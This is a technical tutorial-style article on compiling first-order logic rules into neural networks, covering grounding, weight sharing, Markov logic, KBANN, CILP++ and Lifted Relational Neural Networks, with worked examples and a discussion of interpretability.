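# Compiling First-Order Rules into Neural Networks, and Whether the Result Is Easier to Interpret

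## Relational rules, neural networks and Markov logic

To compile first-order rules into a neural network, a program reads facts about particular individuals and general rules that contain variables. It then generates the network's connections and determines which of them must share the same weight. The values of the weights still come from training on data. This work is part of neural-symbolic computing, which combines logic with neural networks. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes the field's method as a cycle in which researchers translate background knowledge into a network, train it on examples, run it, and then extract symbolic knowledge from it again. The paper attributes robust learning to the network and explanation to the logic. Many people in the field share that expectation and hope that a network built from readable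 rules will itself be easier to read.

### Data without a fixed size

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs. A network for images of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, takes 256 numbers, always in the same order. Friendship data are less regular, since one person may have two friends and another two hundred, and new people can join the group. A list with one place for every possible friendship would grow whenever someone joined, and a network trained on the old length could not accept it. In *Beyond Graph Neural Networks with Lifted Relational Neural Networks*, Sourek, Zelezny and Kuzelka (2020) attribute this problem to the fixed arrays of numbers that neural networks traditionally take as input, which cannot explicitly capture unbounded, irregular data.

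Much of the world's structured data sits in relational databases, where rows of one table refer to rows of other tables. *Relational Deep Learning* (Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews a benchmark of seven of these databases, which range in size from about 74,000 rows to 41 million. The older way to learn from such databases is to flatten them into a single table. An analyst computes a few summary columns for each person, such as the number of friends who smoke, and runs a standard learning algorithm on the result. This works, but the count does not show which friends smoke or whether those friends know each other. *Rel-HNN* (2025) criticizes flattening more generally for often removing valuable relational information.

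The usual remedy today is to turn the database into a graph, with rows as nodes and references between rows as edges, and train a graph neural network on it. In this network, each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. *Neuro-Relational Programs* (Soeteman, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers define the graph in a database query language but the network in separate code. It proposes using one set of rules to define both, and a program can be read either as a query with trainable parts or as a neural architecture. The older methods of compiling rules use the same idea.

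### Predicates, rules and grounding

A database of two people is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It follows an example in *Neural Markov Prolog* (Thomson and Page, 2023), which proposes a rule language for generating neural networks.

```
friend(anna, bob).
smokes(anna).
friend(X, Y) :- friend(Y, X).
smokes(X)    :- friend(X, Y), smokes(Y).
cancer(X)    :- smokes(X).
```

The notation comes from the programming language Prolog. Here *friend*, *smokes* and *cancer* are predicates, which name properties or relations. An atom is a predicate applied to arguments. Lower-case arguments such as anna name individuals, while capitals such as X are variables that can stand for anyone. A ground atom is an atom with no variables, like friend(anna, bob). A literal is an atom or its negation.

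":-" stands for "if" and the comma for "and", so the fourth line means that X smokes if X has a friend Y who smokes. The conclusion before ":-" is the head of the rule, and the conditions after it are the body. The first two lines are facts because they have no body. The third line makes friendship mutual.

The rules are first-order because they contain variables. A propositional system handles only statements about particular things, such as "if anna smokes, anna has cancer", so it needs a new statement for every new person. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) applies this old distinction to current neural models, including many graph networks. Models that learn a separate vector for each known entity have no basis for predictions about a new entity, whereas a rule about X applies to the new entity immediately.

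To apply a rule to actual people, a program grounds it: it replaces the variables with individuals in every permitted way. The cancer rule has one variable and therefore two groundings, one for anna and one for bob. The friendship rule has two variables and four groundings:

- smokes(anna) if friend(anna, anna) and smokes(anna)
- smokes(anna) if friend(anna, bob) and smokes(bob)
- smokes(bob) if friend(bob, anna) and smokes(anna)
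- smokes(bob) if friend(bob, bob) and smokes(bob)

With a hundred people, the same rule has ten thousand groundings. Most have no effect because nothing in the database can make their bodies true. Sourek and colleagues keep only the groundings whose body atoms all follow from the facts and rules. In the example, nothing implies that anna is her own friend or that bob is his own friend, so two of the four groundings are dropped.

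The saving matters because real relational data are sparse. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) reports experiments on a database about one university department, in which 12 predicates and 2,707 individuals gave 4,106,841 possible ground atoms, of which 3,380 were true.

Read as strict logic, the five lines prove more than anyone believes with certainty. Friendship is mutual, so friend(bob, anna) follows. Since anna smokes, bob must smoke too, and both must have cancer. Richardson and Domingos remark that such rules are typically but not always true, and that rules without exceptions are hard to find and cover only a fraction of what people know about a domain. The rules therefore need numbers attached to them, which neural networks and Markov logic do in different ways.

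### Units and shared weights

A neural network consists of units, each of which turns several numbers into one. The unit multiplies every input x by a weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b called the bias:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

It then passes z through a fixed function, classically the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.82 at z = 1.5, and about 0.18 at z = −1.5.

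Suppose one unit represents cancer(anna), and its only input is smokes(anna), set to 1 if she smokes and 0 otherwise. With weight 1.5 and bias 0, the output is 0.82 for a smoker and 0.5 for a non-smoker. A bias of −3 would lower these to 0.18 and 0.05, which is closer to what a doctor would expect. In a network of several layers, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The computation from the first layer to the last is called the forward pass.

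Training adjusts the weights and biases by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the recorded answers. The training program computes the slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a sigmoid unit with the usual loss, cross-entropy, the slope is (output − recorded answer) × input. If anna smokes and the record shows no cancer, the slope for a weight of 1.5 is (0.82 − 0) × 1 = 0.82. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls from 1.5 to about 1.42.

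Suppose we add a second person, bob, with a unit cancer(bob) fed by smokes(bob). This connection could have its own weight, but a compiler normally gives both connections the same one because they come from the same rule. This is called weight sharing. The slope for a shared weight is the sum of the slopes everywhere the network uses it. If both people smoke and only anna has cancer, her unit contributes 0.82 − 1 = −0.18 and his contributes 0.82, so the weight still falls, but more slowly than before. With the bias held at 0, the weight would keep falling until it reached 0. The output for any smoker would then be 0.5, which is the rate of cancer among the smokers in the data. The weight now describes smokers in general. Adding a third person requires no new parameter, so a compiled network can handle data of no fixed size.

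Weight sharing is familiar from the convolutional network, the standard neural network design for images. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, computed each "feature map" by scanning the whole image with a single unit that takes input from one small patch at a time. If the patch measures three by three pixels and the image 16 by 16, the patch has 196 possible positions. Using separate weights for each position would require 1,764 weights, while sharing them requires only nine. The design encodes the assumption that a stroke is the same wherever it appears in an image. A companion paper, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), presents building constraints from the task into the architecture as a general strategy for helping networks generalise.

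In *Lifted Relational Neural Networks*, Šourek, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2015) tie the weights of all units that come from one rule, which they compare to the way a filter ties weights across an image. Nobody has to write the rules by hand. In *Neural Networks for Relational Data*, Kaur, Kunapuli and colleagues (2019) find relational patterns by random walks through the data, then share weights among all instances of a pattern.

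### Markov logic

Richardson and Domingos attach numbers to rules in a different way, one that has an exact meaning in terms of probability. A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every ground atom. With two people, anna and bob, there are eight ground atoms (four for *friend*, two each for *smokes* and *cancer*) and hence 2⁸ = 256 worlds. Strict logic excludes any world that breaks a rule even once, whereas Markov logic only makes it less probable.

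A Markov logic network is a set of pairs (Fᵢ, wᵢ), where Fᵢ is a first-order formula and wᵢ is a real number, its weight. Given a finite set of individuals, it generates a Markov network, which is a probability distribution defined by an undirected graph with weighted features on groups of connected variables. The nodes of this graph are the ground atoms. Each grounding of a formula contributes one feature, equal to 1 in worlds where the ground formula is true and 0 in the others, and all groundings of Fᵢ carry the same weight wᵢ. An edge joins two atoms if some ground formula contains both. The probability of a world is then

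P(world) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(world) )

where nᵢ(world) counts the true groundings of formula i in that world. Z is the sum of the exponential term over all worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. (That sum is also what makes exact inference infeasible for all but small domains.) If two worlds differ only in that one of them breaks a single additional grounding of a formula with weight w, that world is less probable by a factor of e^w.

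The smallest useful case has one person, anna, and one formula, smokes(X) ⇒ cancer(X), with weight 1.5. This gives two ground atoms, smokes(anna) and cancer(anna), and therefore four possible worlds. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so the only world that violates the formula is the one where anna smokes and does not have cancer.

| smokes(anna) | cancer(anna) | True groundings n | exp(1.5 n) | Probability |
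|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 1 | 4.48 | 0.310 |
| false | true | 1 | 4.48 | 0.310 |
| true | true | 1 | 4.48 | 0.310 |
| true | false | 0 | 1 | 0.069 |

Here Z = 3 × 4.48 + 1 = 14.45. To find the probability of cancer given that anna smokes, keep the two worlds in which she smokes and compare them:

P(cancer | smokes) = 4.48 / (4.48 + 1) = 0.82

Dividing top and bottom by e^w gives the general form, 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which Richardson and Domingos derive for any formula of this shape. As w grows, it approaches 1 and the rule becomes strict. At w = 0 it is 0.5, and the rule has no effect. The expression is also the sigmoid of w. The unit for cancer(anna) described earlier, with weight 1.5 and bias 0, gives the same two answers as this Markov logic network, 0.82 if she smokes and 0.5 if she does not. The two formalisms are therefore related, at least when the value of smokes(anna) is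 known.

The rule also has an unwanted effect, which is to shift probability towards not smoking. The two worlds in the table in which anna smokes add up to P(smokes) = 0.38, although nothing in the model specifies that smoking is uncommon. This happens because a non-smoker satisfies the implication with or without cancer, while a smoker satisfies it only with cancer. Richardson and Domingos recommend adding each predicate as a formula by itself with its own weight, which can account for the overall frequency of smoking and leave the rule's weight to represent the dependency.

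An example with two people shows how far such side effects reach. We add the rule that friends of smokers smoke, with weight 1.1, the value Richardson and Domingos give the same clause in their example. If we know that anna and bob are friends and that anna smokes, the weight alone would suggest a probability of σ(1.1) = 0.75 that bob smokes. The formula gives 0.65, because the cancer rule lowers the probability that bob smokes even though nobody has observed anything about his health. Richardson and Domingos note that when formulas share atoms, weights and probabilities no longer correspond one to one. A reader can tell from the weight 1.1 that the rule has an effect and in which direction, but how likely bob is to smoke depends on all the rules together.

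### Three questions inside "more interpretable"

Papers tend to describe the readability of compiled networks in a single phrase. Šourek and colleagues call relational rules "instantly interpretable", and Thomson and Page expect that automatic rule discovery in their language could yield networks that are "far more interpretable". Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the word covers several distinct ideas, and that papers routinely claim interpretability without saying which one they mean. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), researchers still often treat it as one property. It helps to ask three separate questions about compiled networks.

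A reader can tell from the rules why the network is wired as it is, even before training starts. The unit cancer(bob) takes its input from smokes(bob) and not from smokes(anna), because the cancer rule mentions only one person. Anyone who thinks passive smoking matters can find that assumption and change the rule. This is a real advantage, but it comes from the design and would remain even if every weight were random. Convolutional networks have it too. It is easy to say why a filter takes neighbouring pixels as input, but few people would call a trained image classifier transparent for that reason.

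Under Lipton's strictest test, simulatability, a reader can follow a trained network only if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A person could do this for anna and bob in a minute with a calculator, but could not do it for the university department, however clear each rule is. Lipton makes the same point about models known for their clarity, since a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. One response is to extract a short set of rules from the trained network and read those. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) separates the algorithm a network implements from whether a compact program can summarise its behaviour, and observes that extracted rules often approximate the network's decisions without describing its internal computation.

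Another of Lipton's tests, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Although every unit in a compiled network has a label, this doesn't guarantee that the unit passes, because the label comes from the rule and the numbers come from training. Suppose the database records who has cancer but not who smokes, and the *smokes* units take their input from other columns such as age and occupation. Training then favours whatever values help to predict cancer, so a unit called smokes(bob) may track bob's age instead, and the wiring would not reveal this.

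In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard models that combine neural and symbolic parts as typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning stays within bounds and the symbols mean the same thing in both parts. A trace through the symbolic part shows which symbols led to a prediction, but not how the neural part produced them. They cite a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still make correct decisions, because it must stop for both. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the learned concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

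## Turning rules without variables into a network

The approach began with propositional rules, which have no variables. *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier, 1990) presented KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), a program that turns such rules into a network and then trains it on examples. The rules come from an expert or a textbook and need only be roughly right, since training is supposed to correct them. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes in full how the rules are translated into a network.

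### Units that compute AND and OR

KBANN creates a unit for each proposition in the rules. Propositions that the data supply directly become input units, final conclusions become output units, and intermediate conclusions become hidden units. For each rule, KBANN connects the unit for each condition to the unit for the conclusion. The rules must not contain cycles, because cycles would complicate training.

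The weights then have to make each unit behave like its rule. Take a rule with two positive conditions and one negated condition:

```
at_risk :- smokes, older, not exercises.
```

KBANN gives every positive condition the weight ω and every negated condition the weight −ω. If the rule has P positive conditions, KBANN subtracts a threshold of (P − ½)ω from the weighted sum before applying the sigmoid, so the bias b in the earlier formula for z is −(P − ½)ω. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, a value they found by experiment. Here P is 2, so the threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6, and z = 4·smokes + 4·older − 4·exercises − 6.

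| smokes | older | exercises | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0.00005 |

Only the row that satisfies the rule gives an output above 0.5. The same is true for any number of conditions. When all of them hold, the sum is Pω and z is ω/2. Each condition that fails, positive or negated, lowers z by ω, so a single failure brings z to −ω/2.

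For an OR, where any one condition is enough, all weights are ω and the threshold is ω/2. With ω = 4, the output is 0.12 if no condition holds, 0.88 if one does, and 0.998 if two do. KBANN also accepts conditions of the form "at least n of the following", for which the threshold is (n − ½)ω. If no condition is negated, this formula gives the threshold for OR when n = 1 and for AND when n is the total number of conditions.

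These outputs are not exactly 0 and 1, and the difference grows from layer to layer. If *smokes* and *older* were conclusions of other rules, with outputs of 0.88, the unit for *at_risk* would output only 0.74. A larger ω would keep the outputs closer to 0 and 1.

Several rules with the same conclusion need extra units. Suppose A follows from B and C together, and also from D and E together. No single unit can compute this, whatever its weights. The weights of B and C would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would those of D and E, which makes the four together more than twice the threshold. But B and D must not activate the unit, nor must C and E, so the same four weights can add up to at most twice the threshold. KBANN therefore rewrites the rules before it builds anything:

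```
A  :- A1.      A1 :- B, C.
A  :- A2.      A2 :- D, E.
```

The new units A1 and A2 compute AND, and A computes OR. A1 and A2 have no names in the domain, but a reader can still work out what they stand for.

Every part of this construction was known before 1990. Towell and Shavlik credit McCulloch and Pitts, and Kleene, with building logic out of threshold units decades earlier. They describe their own contribution as the idea of training such a network.

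### Room for correction

Training a network with only these connections could adjust the conditions in the rules but could never add a missing one. KBANN therefore adds input units for any features that appear in no rule but that an expert thinks relevant. It numbers each unit by the length of the longest path from an input, then connects every unit to all units one level up, giving the new links a weight of zero. The user can also ask for additional hidden units. Finally, KBANN adds a small random number to every weight, because units with identical weights would otherwise receive identical corrections. The network then has a few links with large weights, which come from the rules, and many with weights near zero, which have almost no effect until training strengthens them. A user who is sure of a rule can mark it as a definition, and training then leaves its weights alone.

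A network built from rules starts out confident even where it is wrong, a training problem that randomly initialised networks mostly avoid. Suppose an output is 0.01 and the right answer is 1. With squared error, the standard loss at the time, the slope contains the factor output × (1 − output) and comes to about −0.01, so the weights hardly change. With cross-entropy this factor cancels and the slope is −0.99. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy and report faster training and better accuracy on new examples.

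### Finding genes in DNA

The main tests came from molecular biology, where textbooks supplied rules and laboratories supplied examples. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of bacterial DNA that precede genes and to which the protein RNA polymerase binds. Each example is a sequence of 57 letters from the DNA alphabet A, C, G and T. With one input unit per possible letter at each position, the network has 228 inputs. Noordewier derived 14 rules from the biological literature, including these:

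```
promoter :- contact, conformation.
contact  :- minus-35, minus-10.
minus-35 :- @-36 'TTGACA'.
```

The last line requires the letters TTGACA beginning 36 positions before the start of the gene. The rule set was useless as a classifier because it accepted none of the 53 promoters in the data and was right only about the 53 sequences that were not promoters.

Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier (1990), in *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)*, list the results of a leave-one-out test, in which each of the 106 examples is classified by a system trained on the other 105. KBANN made 4 errors. A standard network with one hidden layer made 8, a hand-refined method by the biologist O'Neill made 12, a nearest-neighbour method made 13, and the decision-tree learner ID3 made 19. The four-error gap between the two kinds of network is small, but KBANN also did better in other tests. When Towell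 and Shavlik trained on 80 examples and tested on the other 26, KBANN's error rate was 7.5%, about four percentage points lower than the standard network's. It was also at least five points more accurate than EITHER and Labyrinth-k, two systems that revise symbolic rules directly. Cost and Salzberg reported only four promoter errors for their nearest-neighbour method PEBLS, but Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that result, so the comparison remains unresolved.

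The benefit was greatest with small training sets, where KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than the standard network's. KBANN came within five points of its final accuracy after about 15 examples, while the standard network needed more than 50.

The other task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous stretches of genetic sequence before making a protein. The data contain 3,190 sequences of 60 letters. About a quarter have a boundary at the centre where a retained stretch (an exon) is followed by a removed one (an intron), another quarter have the opposite boundary, and the rest have neither. The 23 initial rules classified 61% correctly, mostly by labelling sequences as having neither boundary. They recognised 40% of the intron/exon boundaries and 3% of the exon/intron boundaries. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction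 Gene Sequences)* (1991) gives error rates from ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 of the examples, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth, in rotation.

| Method | Neither (% wrong) | Exon/intron (% wrong) | Intron/exon (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | 4.62 | 7.56 | 8.47 |
| Standard network | 5.29 | 5.74 | 10.75 |
| PEBLS | 6.86 | 8.18 | 7.55 |
| Perceptron (no hidden layer) | 3.99 | 16.32 | 17.41 |
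| ID3 | 8.84 | 10.58 | 13.99 |
| Cobweb (clustering) | 11.80 | 15.04 | 9.46 |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.11 | 11.65 | 9.09 |

Weighted by the approximate size of each class, the error rates are 6.3% for KBANN and 6.8% for the standard network, nearly a tie. With more data, the standard network did better. In the first experiment on this task, reported in Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik's *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, KBANN made less than half as many errors as the standard network with 100 or fewer training examples, but its error rate with the largest training sets was 6.4%, against 5.5% for the standard network. Towell and Shavlik offer two explanations. The splice-junction rules have few intermediate conclusions, so they add little structure. They may also keep the network near a worse solution than it would have learned from plentiful data.

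To test whether KBANN's accuracy came from its structure or its initial weights, Towell and Shavlik built promoter networks with the same connections as KBANN but random weights near zero. These did significantly worse than KBANN and no better than a standard network. The researchers also tried standard networks whose hidden units were initially connected only to the inputs that the rules mention, then restored the missing links in small steps. The best of these beat the standard network but still fell well short of KBANN. Starting with only the relevant inputs therefore accounted for part of the improvement, and Towell and Shavlik think the full benefit probably came from combining the structure with the initial weights.

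Towell and Shavlik deliberately damaged the promoter rules to test how well KBANN tolerates errors. KBANN still beat the standard network after they added one spurious condition for every two original ones. Reversing conditions did more harm, and KBANN did worse than the standard network when 30% of them were reversed. They conclude that doubtful rules are worth including, but definitely false ones should be left out.

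Towell and Shavlik still call what the trained networks learn incomprehensible to humans. To address this, *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) uses the MofN method, which extracts rules on the assumption that training has not changed what the units mean.

### A separate rule for every individual

DNA suits KBANN because every example has the same number of positions. The splice-junction rules use the category Y, meaning "C or T", at any of 60 positions. Two rules with a variable for the position could define Y. Without variables, KBANN needs 120 rules, two for each position, which a loop in its input language writes out. The copies stay consistent in this case because Y is a definition and its weights are frozen.

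Rules that training is supposed to revise have no such protection. To tell KBANN that smoking causes cancer, a user would have to write one rule per person:

```
cancer_anna :- smokes_anna.
cancer_bob  :- smokes_bob.
```

Both links start with a weight of 4. If anna smokes and stays healthy, training lowers the weight on her link and leaves bob's at 4, although her case is evidence about smokers in general. The link for someone added later also starts at 4, regardless of what the network has learned from other people's cases. The rule that friends of smokers smoke has the same problem, since each of its groundings would have its own weights. KBANN would also reject these groundings because they form cycles, with anna's smoking depending on bob's and bob's on anna's.

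In 1994, Towell and Shavlik thought KBANN was unlikely to handle variables in the near future, because no suitable technique existed for binding variables inside a neural network.

### Relational data as a fixed table

One way to avoid the problem is to keep the network propositional and convert the data. *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) introduced CILP, which builds a network from propositional rules, as KBANN does. The network has a single hidden layer with one AND unit per rule, and an output layer with one OR unit per conclusion. If the conclusion of one rule is a condition of another, a fixed link carries the output back to the corresponding input, and CILP repeats the forward pass until the values stop changing.

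França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013), in *Fast relational learning using bottom clause propositionalization with artificial neural networks*, extended CILP to relational data under the name CILP++. For each example, their program collects the known facts connected to the individuals in it and replaces the individuals with variables. They illustrate this with a small family:

```
mother(mom1, daughter1).
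wife(daughter1, husband1).
wife(daughter2, husband2).
```

The positive example motherInLaw(mom1, husband1) becomes a rule with the body mother(A,C), wife(C,B). The negative example motherInLaw(daughter1, husband2) yields only wife(A,C). Every distinct literal then becomes a column of a table:

| Example | mother(A,C) | wife(C,B) | wife(A,C) | Mother-in-law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mom1, husband1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
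| daughter1, husband2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The network has one input per column and trains on the rows. This removes one of KBANN's limits, because no column refers to a particular person and the trained network can classify couples that were not in its training data. CILP++ is also fairly fast. On a data set about Alzheimer's drugs, a standard version took about four hours and twenty minutes, while Aleph, a program that searches for first-order rules directly, took just over eight hours. Aleph was more accurate on that data set (63.6% for CILP++ against 69.5%), but CILP++ was more accurate on one about chemicals that cause mutations (91.7% against 80.9%).

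The conversion loses the connections between columns. The definition depends on the two Cs in mother(A,C) and wife(C,B) being the same woman, but in the table these literals are only two columns that each contain a 1. Suppose a mother has two daughters, whom the program names C and D. Depending on which of them is married to B, the marriage appears as wife(C,B) or wife(D,B). These columns have separate weights, so the network must learn the same fact about mothers-in-law twice. A literal that never occurred in training has no input unit and cannot affect the answer.

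Large databases cause a further loss. On the university data that Richardson and Domingos used, the rows became so long that França and colleagues limited how far the program follows chains of facts, which they say causes "serious information loss". The standard versions of CILP++ reached at most 70% accuracy on this data, compared with Aleph's 85%. The limit may not explain the whole gap, because rebalancing the data with synthetic positive examples raised CILP++'s accuracy to between 73% and 94%. Aleph could not use this rebalanced mix of examples.

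Two years later, França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2015) acknowledged in *Neural Relational Learning Through Semi-Propositionalization of Bottom Clauses* that the original conversion loses most of the information about how literals relate to each other, and that rules extracted from the network have no relational meaning. They proposed combining literals that share a variable found only in the body, so that mother(A,C) and wife(C,B) become a single column meaning "A has a daughter married to B". On four Alzheimer's data sets, this reduced the number of columns, in one case from 856 to 567, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Each column now has its own meaning, but the list of columns is still fixed before training. The network also still treats each row separately, so a prediction that anna smokes cannot be used as evidence about bob.

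## Rules with variables as templates for networks

Lifted Relational Neural Networks (LRNNs) keep the variables in the rules and need no fixed table. The user writes one set of weighted rules, the template, and a program builds a separate network from it for each example. An example is a set of facts about related individuals, such as the atoms and bonds of one molecule. "Lifted" means the rules and weights apply to variables rather than to named individuals. Šourek and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and later described it as a direct extension of KBANN to relational data.

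### Four kinds of unit

In a fuller account from 2018, Šourek and colleagues illustrate the construction with a young horse named star. This is their example with illustrative numbers in place of symbolic weights:

```
0.8 : foal(A) :- parent(A,P), horse(P).
0.5 : foal(A) :- sibling(A,S), horse(S).

0.9 : horse(aida).        1 : parent(star, aida).
0.5 : horse(cheyenne).    1 : parent(star, cheyenne).
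0.8 : horse(dakotta).     1 : sibling(star, dakotta).
```

The atom parent(star, aida) means that aida is a parent of star. Facts, like rules, have weights, and a fact's weight can express how certain it is.

The program first works out which ground atoms follow from the facts, ignoring all weights. It starts with the facts, adds the head of every ground rule whose body atoms are already in the set, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Logicians call the result the least Herbrand model. Here the first pass adds foal(star) and the second adds nothing. As in the smoking example, the program then drops every grounding with a body atom outside this set. Of the 32 groundings that four animals allow, three remain:

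- foal(star) if parent(star, aida) and horse(aida)
- foal(star) if parent(star, cheyenne) and horse(cheyenne)
- foal(star) if sibling(star, dakotta) and horse(dakotta)

A whole rule can be missing from the network for this reason. If the data include a female parent but no male one, a rule that defines *father* produces no units. Weights don't matter at this stage, so a fact with weight 0.01 creates the same connections as one with weight 1.

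The program then creates four kinds of unit, which the papers call neurons.

| Unit | One for each | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | fact | the weight of the fact |
| Atom | ground atom in the set | g∨ of its fact unit and aggregation units |
| Rule | remaining ground rule | g∧ of the atom units in its body |
| Aggregation | rule and ground head | the rule's weight × g* of its rule units |

The user chooses the functions g∧, g∨ and g*. The function g∧ should behave like AND, because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. The other two should behave roughly like OR. The function g* combines several groundings of one rule, such as those for star's two parents, while g∨ combines different rules with the same conclusion, such as the parent rule and the sibling rule.

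### From horses to foals

The simplest choice comes from Gödel's version of fuzzy logic, in which AND is the minimum and OR the maximum. Every atom unit for a given fact has a single input and passes it on unchanged. The rest of the forward pass is short:

| Step | Through parents | Through the sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Rule units | min(1, 0.9) = 0.9 and min(1, 0.5) = 0.5 | min(1, 0.8) = 0.8 |
| Aggregation units | 0.8 × max(0.9, 0.5) = 0.72 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |

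The atom unit for foal(star) takes the larger of the two results, so the output is 0.72.

If g* is the average instead, the parent rule contributes 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.56. The sibling rule still contributes 0.40 because it has only one grounding, and the output falls to 0.56.

Taking the maximum is appropriate when one good match is enough. Aida is very probably a horse, so doubts about cheyenne make no difference. The maximum suits questions such as whether a molecule contains a certain substructure. Taking the average is appropriate when the typical match matters. In Šourek and colleagues' example of predicting flu from diagnosed friends, the maximum gives one ill friend among a hundred the same weight as a hundred ill friends. The average ignores how many friends there are, so one ill friend out of two gives the same result as fifty out of a hundred. For foals, neither choice is quite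 right, because an animal with one horse and one donkey for parents is a mule or a hinny. The text of the rule is the same in every case, so a reader who sees only the rule cannot tell how the network combines the matches.

The result in the flu example also depends on the choice of groundings. If the data include only people with a diagnosis, there are no groundings for healthy friends, and the average covers only ill friends. To get the fraction of friends who are ill, the user has to list the healthy ones with the value 0.

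With minimum and maximum, the outputs are exactly the truth values that fuzzy logic assigns to the atoms. Šourek and colleagues found gradient descent considerably less effective with such functions, however, and used sigmoids for AND and OR:

g∧(b₁, …, bₖ) = σ(a(b₁ + … + bₖ − k + 1 + b₀))

g∨(b₁, …, bₘ) = σ(a(b₁ + … + bₘ + b₀))

With a = 6 and b₀ = −0.5, these are the AND and OR units of KBANN with ω = 6. They also let a weaker rule raise the output. If g* remains the maximum, the output for foal(star) is 0.98 with the sibling rule and 0.79 without it. Under Gödel's functions, removing the sibling rule doesn't change the output, because its value of 0.40 is below the maximum of 0.72. With sigmoid units, a rule can also lower the output. In another of the paper's examples, stress and obesity each raise a person's predicted blood pressure, while a rule with weight −1 lowers it for people who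 exercise.

### A different network for every example

The horses form a single example. Chemistry shows better why the shape of the network has to change. This template predicts whether a molecule is toxic:

```
w1 : gr1(X) :- oxygen(X).      w2 : gr1(X) :- hydrogen(X).
w3 : gr2(X) :- oxygen(X).      w4 : gr2(X) :- hydrogen(X).
w5 : toxic  :- gr1(A), bond(A,B), gr2(B).
```

The predicates *gr1* and *gr2* are hidden, meaning they do not appear in any data set. Training determines how strongly each element belongs to each group, but what the group means has to be worked out separately.

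A hydrogen molecule has two atoms and one bond. The data list the bond in both directions, so the last rule has two groundings. Water has three atoms and two bonds, which gives four groundings and a larger network. The hydrogen network does not use w1 or w3, because the molecule contains no oxygen. But both networks use w2, w4 and w5, so training on one changes the predictions for the other. The rules also produce a suitable network for a molecule whose shape never occurred in training, whereas CILP++ can use only the columns it created during training.

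### Why the gradients add up

Training minimises the total loss over all examples. The program builds every network once at the start and records which template weight each connection uses. It then goes through the networks in random order, computes the gradients for one network at a time, and updates the template.

As in the cancer example with anna and bob, the slopes of a shared weight's copies add up. This follows from the chain rule. Treat the weights in a network as separate numbers u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for a moment. Ordinary backpropagation gives the slope of the loss J for each of them. If u₁ and u₂ are both copies of w, each changes at the same rate as w, so du₁/dw = du₂/dw = 1 and

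dJ/dw = (∂J/∂u₁)(du₁/dw) + (∂J/∂u₂)(du₂/dw) = ∂J/∂u₁ + ∂J/∂u₂

This holds even when one copy feeds into another. If the output is y = u₁u₂x, the slopes of y with respect to u₁ and u₂ are u₂x and u₁x. Since both copies equal w, the slopes add up to 2wx, which is also the derivative of w²x with respect to w.

In an LRNN, the copies belong to the aggregation units, so a rule has one copy of its weight for each ground head. Star's two parents share a single copy. Suppose that cheyenne is also the only recorded parent of rex, and that rex is not a foal. With minimum and maximum, the output for foal(rex) is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. With the loss ½(output − target)², the slopes for the parent rule's weight are:

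- star: (0.72 − 1) × 0.9 = −0.252
- rex: (0.40 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.200

The sum is −0.052. With a step size of 0.3, the weight rises from 0.8 to about 0.816. Star alone would have raised it to about 0.876, but rex is evidence against the rule.

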